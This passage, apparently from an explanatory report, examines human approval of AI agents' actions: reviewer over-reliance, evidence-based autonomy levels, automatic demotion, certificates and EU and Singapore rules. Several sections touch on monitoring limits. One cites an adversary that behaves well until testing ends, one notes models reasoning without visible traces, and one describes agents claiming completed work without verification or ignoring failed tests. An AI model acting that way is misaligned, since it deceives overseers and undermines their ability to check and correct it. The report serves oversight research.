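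Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with people intervening when something goes wrong rather than approving every step. That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. The study didn't measure whether people interrupted in time or how many errors they missed.

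On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval made up 11%. Such questions are a useful addition to human monitoring because they don't depend on anyone watching the screen. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

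These habits may not transfer to other work. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test before release. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring optional and later review easier.

### Why finished work looks fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's finished work. They gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent that changed the code directly. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. They had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

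Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own code.

In one task, which is close to the shop's business, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge and an equal refund would expose the mistake, since the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge wouldn't. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant.

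Expertise and time both seem to matter. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups are small. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The extra time includes making the repair, so it doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects.

For the shop, "Is there an earlier refund on this order, and did the agent subtract it?" is a better question for a reviewer than "Does this refund look right?" because it points to the evidence that would reveal a particular mistake.

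### Making errors cheap to find

Earlier studies mostly found that explaining an AI's decision didn't stop people from accepting wrong answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that whether explanations help depends on how much work they save. Across five experiments, 731 people had to find the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time.

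When an AI suggested the exit to a small or medium maze, highlighting its route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, highlighting reduced these mistakes, because following a line is far easier than solving the maze. Later experiments varied how hard the explanation was to check, for instance by replacing the highlighted line with written directions. Over-reliance fell more when checking was easier, and it also fell when correct answers earned more money. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so a display that makes checking easier may help more than telling tired reviewers to concentrate.

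Wrong routes in these mazes were easy to spot because they crossed a wall, but few wrong refunds are so obvious. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test for agents. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request itself gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

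Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, with one of four displays:

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| With the exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| With the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
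| Same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. It is uncertain whether organising them helped further, because the adjusted difference could plausibly be anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the last two displays. Half the requests were harmful, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. An employee who sees one bad refund in ten or twenty would probably do worse with the same display.

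The extra evidence doubled the time per decision, but only to about half a minute. For refunds, the shop could show the claim, the order, any earlier refunds and the relevant rule side by side. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends that prompts show whether someone can undo the action, and how.

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

Another approach makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographed meals. A simulated AI offered suggestions in most cases. In one design, people chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in a third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

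People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation at once, but they still accepted some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so a company that uses these designs may help its most careful reviewers more than the others.

The pause came before the suggestion, when people could still form their own view, so the experiment doesn't show that a countdown on an "approve" button would help. A reviewer could spend the countdown waiting to click. For refunds of 100 euros or more, an employee could enter an amount before seeing the agent's. Doing this for every doubtful small refund would take longer than the current four minutes, so the shop might do it only for a few chosen at random.

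### Fewer requests are not enough

If too many prompts wear people out, sending fewer should help. Yan compared three ways of reducing prompts with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overstepping actions blocked | Overstepping actions approved when asked |
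|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model allows some actions and sends the rest to the person | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The person's own standing rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The model removed eight prompts per person without letting any overstepping action through unseen, but people were no better at refusing the bad actions that remained. The standing rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Yan can't tell why this group approved more often than the others. People felt similarly in control in all three groups, so the shop shouldn't use its employees' sense of control as a measure of safety.

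Eighteen decisions with nothing real at stake are too few to test fatigue, and the early and late rates in Anthropic's experiment are still a good reason to keep the queue short. But if the remaining requests are just as puzzling, a shorter queue saves time without improving the check. The requests that reach a person should be ones where the person can find out or judge something the program can't.

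### Practice for rare failures

As an agent becomes more reliable, its reviewers get less practice. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the experience they need when the automation fails.

Their experiment suggests that alertness can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

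The shop can provide practice by planting errors. Suppose it adds three wrong refunds a day to the queue, and software blocks their payment. Reviewing them takes 12 minutes and costs 6 euros. After 30 days the shop has 90 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about 10 percentage points. The planted cases should include double refunds and faked photos, and some should come late in the day. The shop should tell employees that it plants errors, and soon after each review it should tell them which ones they missed.

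Without such a test, the shop might not notice a decline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that oversight can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before a failure gets through. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long runs of approvals. Both take little extra work, but their study didn't test either.

### When a program may replace the person

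On this evidence, human approval is not necessarily safer than automated review. An automated reviewer may replace the person for a class of actions if it catches more planted errors than the shop's employees do at their normal workload, without blocking many good actions. It must also have the information needed to tell good actions from bad ones, and the shop must be able to tolerate the errors it misses. Someone should still audit a sample of its decisions, including approvals.

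Small refunds could meet these conditions. The 400 doubtful cases contain about 50 errors, and employees miss 20 of them. A program that caught 89% would miss five or six, but that rate is for catching dangerous computer commands and may be far too high for faked photos. The shop has to measure the rate on refunds by having employees and the program judge the same cases. The shop can then leave the clear cases to the program and give employees those that require phoning a customer or interpreting a rule.

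The reviewer should judge actions and their recorded effects, not the agent's account of its thinking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Some decisions remain with people however good the reviewer becomes. They have to set the refund rules, decide which mistakes are acceptable and at what rate, and answer to customers who dispute the outcome. A program can apply a limit but has no authority to set it. People also have to authorise the actions on the approval floor.

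For account deletions, the shop should use both a program and an employee, but have them check different things. Suppose the program catches 89% of wrongful deletions. Each wrongful deletion the agent proposes still costs the shop an average of 550 euros. If an employee reads the same request and catches 5% of what the program missed, as the testers did, the review saves about 28 euros per wrongful deletion. A review costs 2 euros, so it saves money overall only if more than one in 14 proposed deletions is wrongful.

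If the employee instead looks at different evidence and catches 60% of the remaining errors, the saving is 330 euros, and the review pays for itself even if only one deletion in 165 is wrong. The program can check the account number, the order history and the unspent credit, while the employee reads what the customer wrote.

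## Raising or lowering the level on evidence

The shop has begun selling small furniture, such as stools and side tables. The agent has no track record with these goods, so they start at L2 on the shop's chosen scale, where an employee approves every furniture refund under 100 euros, about 30 a day. At L3 the agent would pay these refunds alone, as it already does in clear cases for other goods. Moving a class of actions up a level is called promotion, and moving it down is called demotion.

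Jarmak describes a procedure for raising the autonomy level of one action class at a time. The company defines a correct outcome, records every proposal, estimates how uncertain the results are, checks that reviewers understand what the agent does, and then raises the class by one level. The procedure draws on one practitioner's article and one controlled study, so it is a sensible default but unproven.

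### Recording every proposal

An action can run without an error message and still fail. In Jarmak's examples, a command to restart a service finishes normally but the service never recovers, and a team accepts a code change, then reverses it when the live system breaks. The shop could count a furniture refund as successful only if the right amount reached the right card, the agent subtracted any earlier refund, and nobody had to correct the case within 30 days.

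The record should include proposals that employees rejected or didn't answer in time, since leaving them out removes many of the cases that went badly. For example, if the agent proposes 100 furniture refunds, a second employee works out all 100 from the records, without seeing the proposals or the first employee's decisions.

| First employee's decision | Proposals | Agent's proposal was wrong |
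|---|---|---|
| Approved unchanged | 84 | 4 |
| Approved after a change | 9 | 4 |
| Rejected | 4 | 2 |
| No answer within a day | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 10 |

The approval rate is 100% if the shop counts only the refunds it paid, 93% if it counts all proposals, and 84% if it counts only those approved without a change. The shop couldn't have worked out the agent's 10% error rate from any of these figures.

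Changes need their own entry because a reviewer may correct every proposal before approving it. In Jarmak's example, a reviewer approves database queries only after fixing the time range or the target. The approval rate is 100%, but an agent working alone would repeat the mistake every time. The shop should also note what the employee changed. Here, four of the nine changes corrected the amount, and the other five only reworded the message to the customer.

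Every reversal, however late, has to be recorded against the original proposal, or delayed failures will count as successes. If reviewers approve more proposals unchanged and reversals also rise, the reviewers may be checking less carefully. Jarmak treats this combination as a reason not to raise the agent's level.

### The 95% rule

A few good results can produce an impressive rate by chance. With 9 unchanged approvals out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to almost 100%. With 90 out of 100, the range is 82% to 95%.

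Bala Priya C (2026) suggests in *When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval?* that an agent that runs computer services is ready for more autonomy when people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes. Jarmak points out that the article offers no measurements to support this figure.

The rule also measures the agent and its reviewers together, so a team with careless reviewers will reach 95% sooner. The shop's reviewers catch 60% of errors. If they approve 95% of proposals unchanged, and every change or rejection corrects a real error, the agent is wrong in 5% ÷ 0.6 = 8.3% of cases. With reviewers who catch only 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the same approval rate would mean that the agent is wrong in 37% of cases.

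### How many clean cases are enough

Under the cost formula behind the confidence threshold, reviewing refunds costs more than it saves once the agent gets fewer than 1 in 24 wrong. The shop needs evidence that the agent's error rate for furniture is below 1 in 24 before it drops the routine review.

If the agent gets a share e of refunds wrong, the chance of n correct refunds in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence, an approximation known as the rule of three. After 72 correct refunds in a row, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/72, or 1 in 24.

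| Action class | Error limit | Clean cases needed | Time to check them at 4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture refund under 100 euros | 1 in 24 | 72 | About 5 hours |
| Larger refund, if an error costs 300 euros | 1 in 90 | 270 | 18 hours |
| Account deletion | 1 in 1,500 | 4,500 | 300 hours |

A common rule is to promote an agent after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that ten clean approvals can't rule out an error rate as high as 25.9%. That is an upper limit, but if all error rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of a mistake on the eleventh action would be about 8%. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their own software, which controls agents' commands, still uses ten as its default.

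Even a good agent, with a true error rate of 1%, would get all 72 cases right only 48% of the time. If each error resets the count to zero, as in Taneja and Weber's design, the shop would need to check about 106 cases on average before this agent passed. It could instead decide beforehand to check 112 cases and allow one error, which the agent would pass 69% of the time, or 149 cases and allow two, which it would pass 81% of the time. The upper limit on the error rate would be the same. But the shop must not start with 72 cases and extend the test whenever it finds an error, because that gives a poor agent extra chances to pass.

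The same method works for records the shop already has. In its earlier calibration test, the 600 refunds with the highest confidence included six errors. That gives an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate, so the shop can justify paying such refunds without review.

### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three works only if the cases are independent. If 40 of the 72 refunds concern one batch of stools with the same cracked leg, the shop has learned little about refunds for its side tables. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that uses the same formula for robots, warns that trials may be related if they share equipment or operators. The shop should spread its 72 cases over different products, weeks and kinds of damage.

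The 72 cases also have to show what the agent would have done alone. Taneja and Weber point out that a log of approved actions measures the error rate with a reviewer present, but the company wants the rate without one. They know of no way to work out that rate from the log alone. The shop can get close to it by having the second employee judge the agent's original proposal before anyone corrects it.

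Passing the test shows only that reviewing every refund would cost at least as much as it saved. It doesn't mean that mistakes are rare. At an error rate of exactly 1 in 24, the 30 furniture refunds a day would include 1.25 wrong ones on average, costing 100 euros in total.

Testing many classes also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If the shop tests 20 product groups whose error rates are all just above the limit, it should expect one to pass.

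### Why deletions may never qualify

If customers request three deletions a day, collecting 4,500 cases takes about four years. Checking them costs 9,000 euros on top of the ordinary reviews. Each review the shop then skipped would save 2 euros, so even if the agent never made a mistake, the shop would need another 4,500 deletions to recover the cost of the test.

A perfect record would still leave considerable risk. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,500 would make about three wrongful deletions in the next 4,500, which would cost 15,000 euros. If a single error resets the count, an agent that gets 1 deletion in 3,000 wrong would need more than 10,000 deletions on average to qualify, even though its error rate is half the permitted rate.

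These figures support Jarmak's argument that a company may never collect enough cases to promote such an action, so deletions still require approval. Under Taneja and Weber's stricter rule, software sorts commands into 33 classes and never promotes the 13 most severe, because a clean record doesn't make an irreversible action reversible.

Better safeguards could change this faster than a longer record. If the shop kept deleted accounts recoverable for 30 days, a wrongful deletion might cost 100 euros instead of 5,000. The error limit would then be 1 in 30, and 90 clean cases would be enough.

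### Moving up one level

Before raising the autonomy level for furniture refunds, the shop should check that its employees could still take over. Jarmak suggests asking reviewers to predict what an action will affect, explain how to undo it and find the evidence for it before they see the answer. The controlled study behind this advice found that developers' limited understanding of an agent made them less willing to increase automation, even as the agent became more capable.

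The refunds then move from L2 to L3 and no further. At L3 the shop keeps the one-hour hold on payments and audits a sample, whereas at L4 it might hear about a problem only from a customer. An employee must authorise the move to L3, because any change to the agent's own limits is on the approval floor.

### Moving down automatically

The shop shouldn't wait for a meeting to demote the agent. A mistaken demotion means staff do some unnecessary reviews, but failing to demote a bad agent lets wrong refunds continue until somebody notices.

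Suppose an employee works out 10 of the 30 furniture refunds from scratch each day, which takes 40 minutes. This gives the shop 50 results every five days. If three or more of those 50 refunds were wrong, the payment software moves furniture refunds back to L2.

| True error rate | Chance that one batch of 50 triggers a demotion |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 89% |

A good agent would be wrongly demoted about once a year. An error rate of 5%, just above the limit, might go unnoticed for a few batches, but those errors cost little more than the reviews would. Some events, such as a payment to the wrong person, should trigger an immediate demotion. Bala Priya C would also require approval for every action during a declared major incident, when a wrong action can do more damage than usual.

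The shop also needs enough staff to handle a demotion. Returning furniture to L2 adds 30 reviews, or two hours of work, on the day it happens. If nobody has the time, customers wait, and someone will be tempted to switch the rule off.

### Three schemes for earning autonomy

Three papers from 2026 propose fuller versions of such rules. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, the same two authors in an earlier paper, express promotion as a formula. Their agent starts by observing, then writes drafts that stay in isolation, then drafts for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. For each skill, the system records ρ, the share of outputs in a batch that a person corrected. Beyond the first step, the agent moves up if

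ρ(now) < ρ(three batches ago), and ρ(now) ≤ a fixed limit, and the quality check passes, and a person authorises it

The quality check applies only if the company has a validated way to score outputs. The system demotes the agent automatically when corrections rise above another limit or when the work seems too different from what the agent has handled before. To move back up, the agent has to meet all the conditions again, including a new authorisation.

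An agent that never needed a correction would fail the formula's first condition, because zero is not less than zero. More seriously, an agent can satisfy the formula just because its reviewers are inattentive. If the agent keeps making errors in 10% of cases but reviewers go from catching 60% of the errors to catching 30%, the correction rate falls from 6% to 3% and the agent appears to improve. Weber and Taneja recommend planting test cases to check the reviewers. The formula also has no minimum batch size, so the shop would have to add the sample sizes calculated above.

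*Soei* ties each autonomy level for coding agents to evidence that their changes work. An agent may hand back edits without step-by-step approval if it has verified each claim of finished work or clearly marked the claim as unverified. Several agents may build on each other's work only if at least 95% of the tasks they report as complete were checked after the last edit. For unattended delivery, the company also needs a signed record of how each piece of software was produced, and the agent loses this level automatically if its results get worse.

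Current practice is far from that 95%. In 45 real sessions by one developer, only 42% of the tasks that the agent marked complete after editing code had a check between the edit and the claim. About 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit. These figures overstate how well the work was verified, because the prototype detects only that a check ran and counts even a failed test as proof. A company that used the prototype to decide promotions today could promote an agent that runs tests and ignores the results.

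Angelidis and colleagues propose five stages for agents that make maps from satellite images after disasters:

1. The agent answers benchmark questions, including some that have no answer, and repeats each task five times.
2. It replays past emergencies with the images available at the time, and experts compare its maps with those that analysts delivered.
3. It works on live emergencies in the background, but nobody releases its maps.
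4. Its maps enter the normal quality control.
5. It handles minor subtasks alone, and loses this permission if its performance drifts.

Requiring an agent to succeed every time it repeats a task is a demanding test. If runs were independent, an agent that is right 90% of the time would get five out of five runs right on only 59% of tasks. A good record on short tasks is also weak evidence for raising an agent's level on long ones. On one disaster-mapping benchmark, the best of five agents trailed an expert procedure by 7 percentage points on tasks with two or three tool calls and by 56 points on tasks with eleven or more.

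| | Weber and Taneja | *Soei* | Angelidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for promotion | Few corrections, and fewer than before | Proof that finished work was checked | Results from each stage |
| Demotion | Automatic | Automatic | After a failure or any drift |
| What the authors tested | Quality of drafts on 40 to 60 prompts per condition | Gaps in the evidence from 45 sessions | No agent; they reanalysed 12 benchmark studies |
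| What remains a proposal | Promotion and demotion rules | Levels and their requirements | All five stages |

None of the papers shows that its rules promote good agents and hold back bad ones. The drafts in Weber and Taneja's pilot improved, but an AI model scored them and no agent changed level. According to Angelidis and colleagues, no mapping agent has formally passed even the first of their stages, because no benchmark yet reports everything that stage requires.

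The background stage is the most useful for the shop. If employees settle furniture refunds themselves while the agent drafts proposals they can't see, every case has an independent answer to compare with the agent's proposal. The shop gets its 72 checked cases in three days with no work beyond settling the refunds, and tired reviewers can't distort the result.

### Two schemes in real use

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network faults at a major cloud provider. To move up a level, an agent has to meet thresholds for successful repairs, unnecessary actions, rollbacks and human overrides over a minimum period. If failures rise for one type of fault, the agent drops a level for that type only. If they rise everywhere, the whole system can go back to only giving advice.

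Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood faults on its own, and that fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary. So automatic demotion can work in a large live system. But the paper doesn't give the limits, the number of incidents or how often agents moved up or down, so another company can't tell whether the rules made good decisions or were ever seriously tested.

Utah is reducing human review in stages for an AI system from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions. Doctors review the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew in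 the first five months. Doctronic's own doctors supplied these data, and the state has begun an independent review.

A threshold based on the number of patients doesn't specify how many errors are acceptable. Even 250 renewals without an error would be consistent with an error rate of 1.2%, which may be far too high if some errors cause dangerous drug interactions. The 9% disagreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of those renewals would have harmed someone. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked in March for a halt.

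### What resets the record

An agent's record describes only one configuration of it. Jarmak argues that a new model, a new prompt or a change to the software around the model raises the question of whether the agent's level is still justified. Adding a tool should raise it too, since the agent can then make new kinds of mistakes. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, tie each approval to one version of an agent and require more test cases and a higher pass mark for higher levels.

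New reviewers matter if the agent's record consists of approvals, because a stricter or more lenient person changes the approval rate even when the agent hasn't changed. They matter much less if the organization checks the agent's work against answers it has worked out independently.

Restarting the count after each model update is practical for furniture but not for deletions. If the supplier updates the model every two months, the shop can collect 72 new furniture cases in the first three days. It would see only about 180 deletions before the next update, so it would never reach the 4,500 it needs.

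The shop can shorten a reset by testing the new version on old cases with known answers while the payment step is switched off. If the new version makes errors that the old one didn't, refunds go back to L2 straight away. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the shop may have adjusted the prompt until those cases came out right, so it should still check some new cases before restoring the level.

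### Good behaviour during the test

An agent may also behave differently after the assessment. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can rule out an attacker who waits until a system passes before interfering, although continued monitoring with the power to withdraw approval can limit the extra harm.

The shop faces a more ordinary version of this problem with its customers. Once dishonest customers learn that nobody reviews furniture refunds under 100 euros, they may start claiming 95 euros for stools that arrived intact. The 72 clean cases would have been accurate when the shop collected them, but the promotion itself would then raise the error rate.

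The daily audit should therefore continue as long as the agent works alone. The shop should choose the cases at random after the agent has decided on the payment, so neither the agent nor the customer can tell which ones an employee will check. The best time for the audit is during the one-hour hold.

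## Auditing a ladder from outside: rules, certificates and tests

The shop has set its own levels, run its own tests and judged its own results. An insurer, a large business customer or a regulator may want an outside auditor to check this work. The auditor needs a standard to check against, and current law and official guidance supply only parts of one.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't define an AI agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that existing rules still apply to agents, because planning over several steps and calling tools independently increase risks that the law already addresses. The European Commission calls its regulatory views on agents preliminary.

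The Act's rule on human oversight is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. It covers only high-risk systems, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
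- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state.

The last requirement is harder to meet for an agent than for a system that only gives advice. If someone stops the shop's agent after it sends a payment but before it records the payment, the agent may pay the customer again when it restarts. A safe stop would have to finish or cancel the payment first.

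Oversight must also match the system's "level of autonomy", but Article 14 contains no scale for measuring autonomy. It doesn't mention planning or confidence thresholds, and it requires approval before an action only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

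Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the core obligations for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in the national arrangements for checking compliance. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Companies often give agents new models and tools, so whether the rules cover an existing agent will often depend on which changes count as significant.

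Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, lists the sensitive areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Lamp refunds don't seem to fall under any of these, so Article 14 probably won't apply to the shop. It probably would if the shop used the same agent to screen job applicants.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Cuatrecasas summarises them, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, regardless of human involvement. Placing such a hiring agent at the bottom of an autonomy ladder therefore wouldn't exempt it. The guidelines aren't binding, but Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

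### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

Singapore's guidance is much more specific. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), deals only with agents. It recommends measures but imposes no legal duties (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)).

The framework has four levels of human involvement, adapted from the five user roles of Feng and colleagues. A person approves every action at the lowest level of autonomy, significant steps at the next, and only critical steps or failures at the third. At the highest level, nobody approves anything, though someone may audit the actions later.

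| | Article 14 of the AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy levels | Mentions "level of autonomy" but has no scale | Four levels of human involvement |
| Planning | Not mentioned | Log the plan, and consider letting a person edit it before work starts |
| Approval of actions | Only for remote biometric identification | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |
| Confidence | No threshold | Show a confidence score in approval requests; its oversight advice sets no threshold |
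| Binding | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |

The framework includes making payments and sending messages among its examples of irreversible actions, so on a strict reading an employee would have to approve every refund and email. But its description of the third level mentions only payments above a predefined amount. The shop's 100-euro limit fits this looser reading, and the one-hour hold makes the limit easier to defend.

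IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent, because a low rate may mean that they approve without looking. An auditor can't interpret this rate without knowing how often the agent is wrong. About 50 of the shop's 400 doubtful refunds are wrong, so reviewers who caught only 13.6% of those errors would overrule the agent in 1.7% of cases. Perfect reviewers would have the same rate if the agent were wrong in only 1.7% of cases.

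One of IMDA's case studies describes a ladder in use at Dayos, an automation company. Dayos rated each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The remaining 10% include security changes, which the agent isn't allowed to handle. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so an outsider can't tell whether it put the boundaries in the right places.

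In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general AI Risk Management Framework, organised around four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) rather than autonomy levels. Liu and colleagues describe it as influential but largely voluntary, and argue that such general frameworks weren't designed for the problems agents raise. They also report that SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's guidance on the risks of banks' models, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. The French, British and Spanish data protection authorities have all commented on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

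### A certificate for the highest permitted level

An outside check can be justified even where no law requires one. Liu and colleagues sort agents into three risk tiers using twelve ratings, including how far an agent can carry out transactions and whether its actions are reversible. An agent belongs in the top tier if it has at least one high rating or is at autonomy level L5. The shop's agent pays out money and can delete accounts permanently, so it would belong in the top tier at any autonomy level. Liu and colleagues recommend third-party validation, among other controls, for that tier.

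Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate as one form of this validation. It would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company could issue it. A company that depends on developers' fees would have a reason to be lenient, so buyers would need to know who paid for the certificate.

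The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher.
2. The issuer runs its own private tests to see whether the agent's behaviour matches the case.
3. If it does, the issuer grants a certificate for that level. If it doesn't, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.
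4. After a change to the agent or its environment, the developer submits an updated agent and case.

Feng and colleagues model the autonomy case on the safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. An autonomy case argues only that an agent operates at a given level. An agent could stay reliably at L4, asking before every consequential action, and still do harm because its user approves everything. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests of whether an agent can earn money by itself. An L5 agent might pass such a test while an L4 agent fails it, but if the L4 agent needs only one click from a user, the two are about equally risky.

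Certificates could be useful when agents from different companies work together. Each certificate would be stored with the agent's other data, where other agents and their developers could read it. A team of only L1 agents would get nothing done, because each would wait for instructions. A team of L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or audit it.

Renewal depends on someone noticing that conditions have changed. A developer knows when it adds a tool, but may not notice a change in the environment. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose tests assumed normal markets, so a severe disruption makes them irrelevant even though nobody has altered the agent. Shajari's system is meant to detect this and reduce the agent's authority automatically. The shop would face a similar problem if a large batch of faked photos arrived. A certificate should therefore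 list the conditions under which the tests hold, not just "L4, valid for one year".

### Measuring how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation to find an agent's level. The tester chooses a target score and has the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If the agent reaches the target, it counts as L5. If not, a human or AI helper joins the next round and gives help typical of L4, such as approving and rejecting actions. The help increases with each round, to L3 and then further, until the agent reaches the target. The helper records every contribution, and the tester derives the level from those records. An L1 result takes five rounds, so a tester can save money by starting at the level that seems likely.

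For example, the shop's agent got 944 of 1,000 test refunds right on its own. With a target of 90%, it passes in the first round and counts as L5, but with a target of 95% it fails. When employees then review the 100 refunds with the lowest stated confidence, wrong refunds fall from 56 to 44. This raises the success rate to 95.6%, which meets the 95% target, so the agent counts as L4. The level therefore depends on the target, and Feng and colleagues don't suggest one.

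The number of interventions an agent needs also depends on the helper. In the test of Magentic-UI described earlier, the simulated user supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks. A very able helper might get a weak agent to the target with a few interventions, while a careless one might need many.

The larger problem is that this evaluation measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate is supposed to limit how much independence it gets. The evaluation would give a poor refund agent that succeeds only when an employee plans every case the lowest level, L1, even if the agent held the payment credentials and could pay out money with nobody watching. An excellent agent that needs no help would count as L5, even if the shop required an employee to approve every payment. The evaluation does pick up some design limits, because an agent whose software enforced that rule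 during the test would stall in the first round and fail. But rating autonomy by the help an agent needs fits badly with Feng and colleagues' own argument that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

The evaluation can still help the issuer of a certificate rule out a level, because an agent that reaches an acceptable score only with L3 help should not be certified for L4. But the issuer also needs evidence that the agent can't act above its level, which requires testing it without that help. If nobody answers an approval request, the action should not happen. Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, the best evidence is that a gate outside the agent holds the credentials.

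### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

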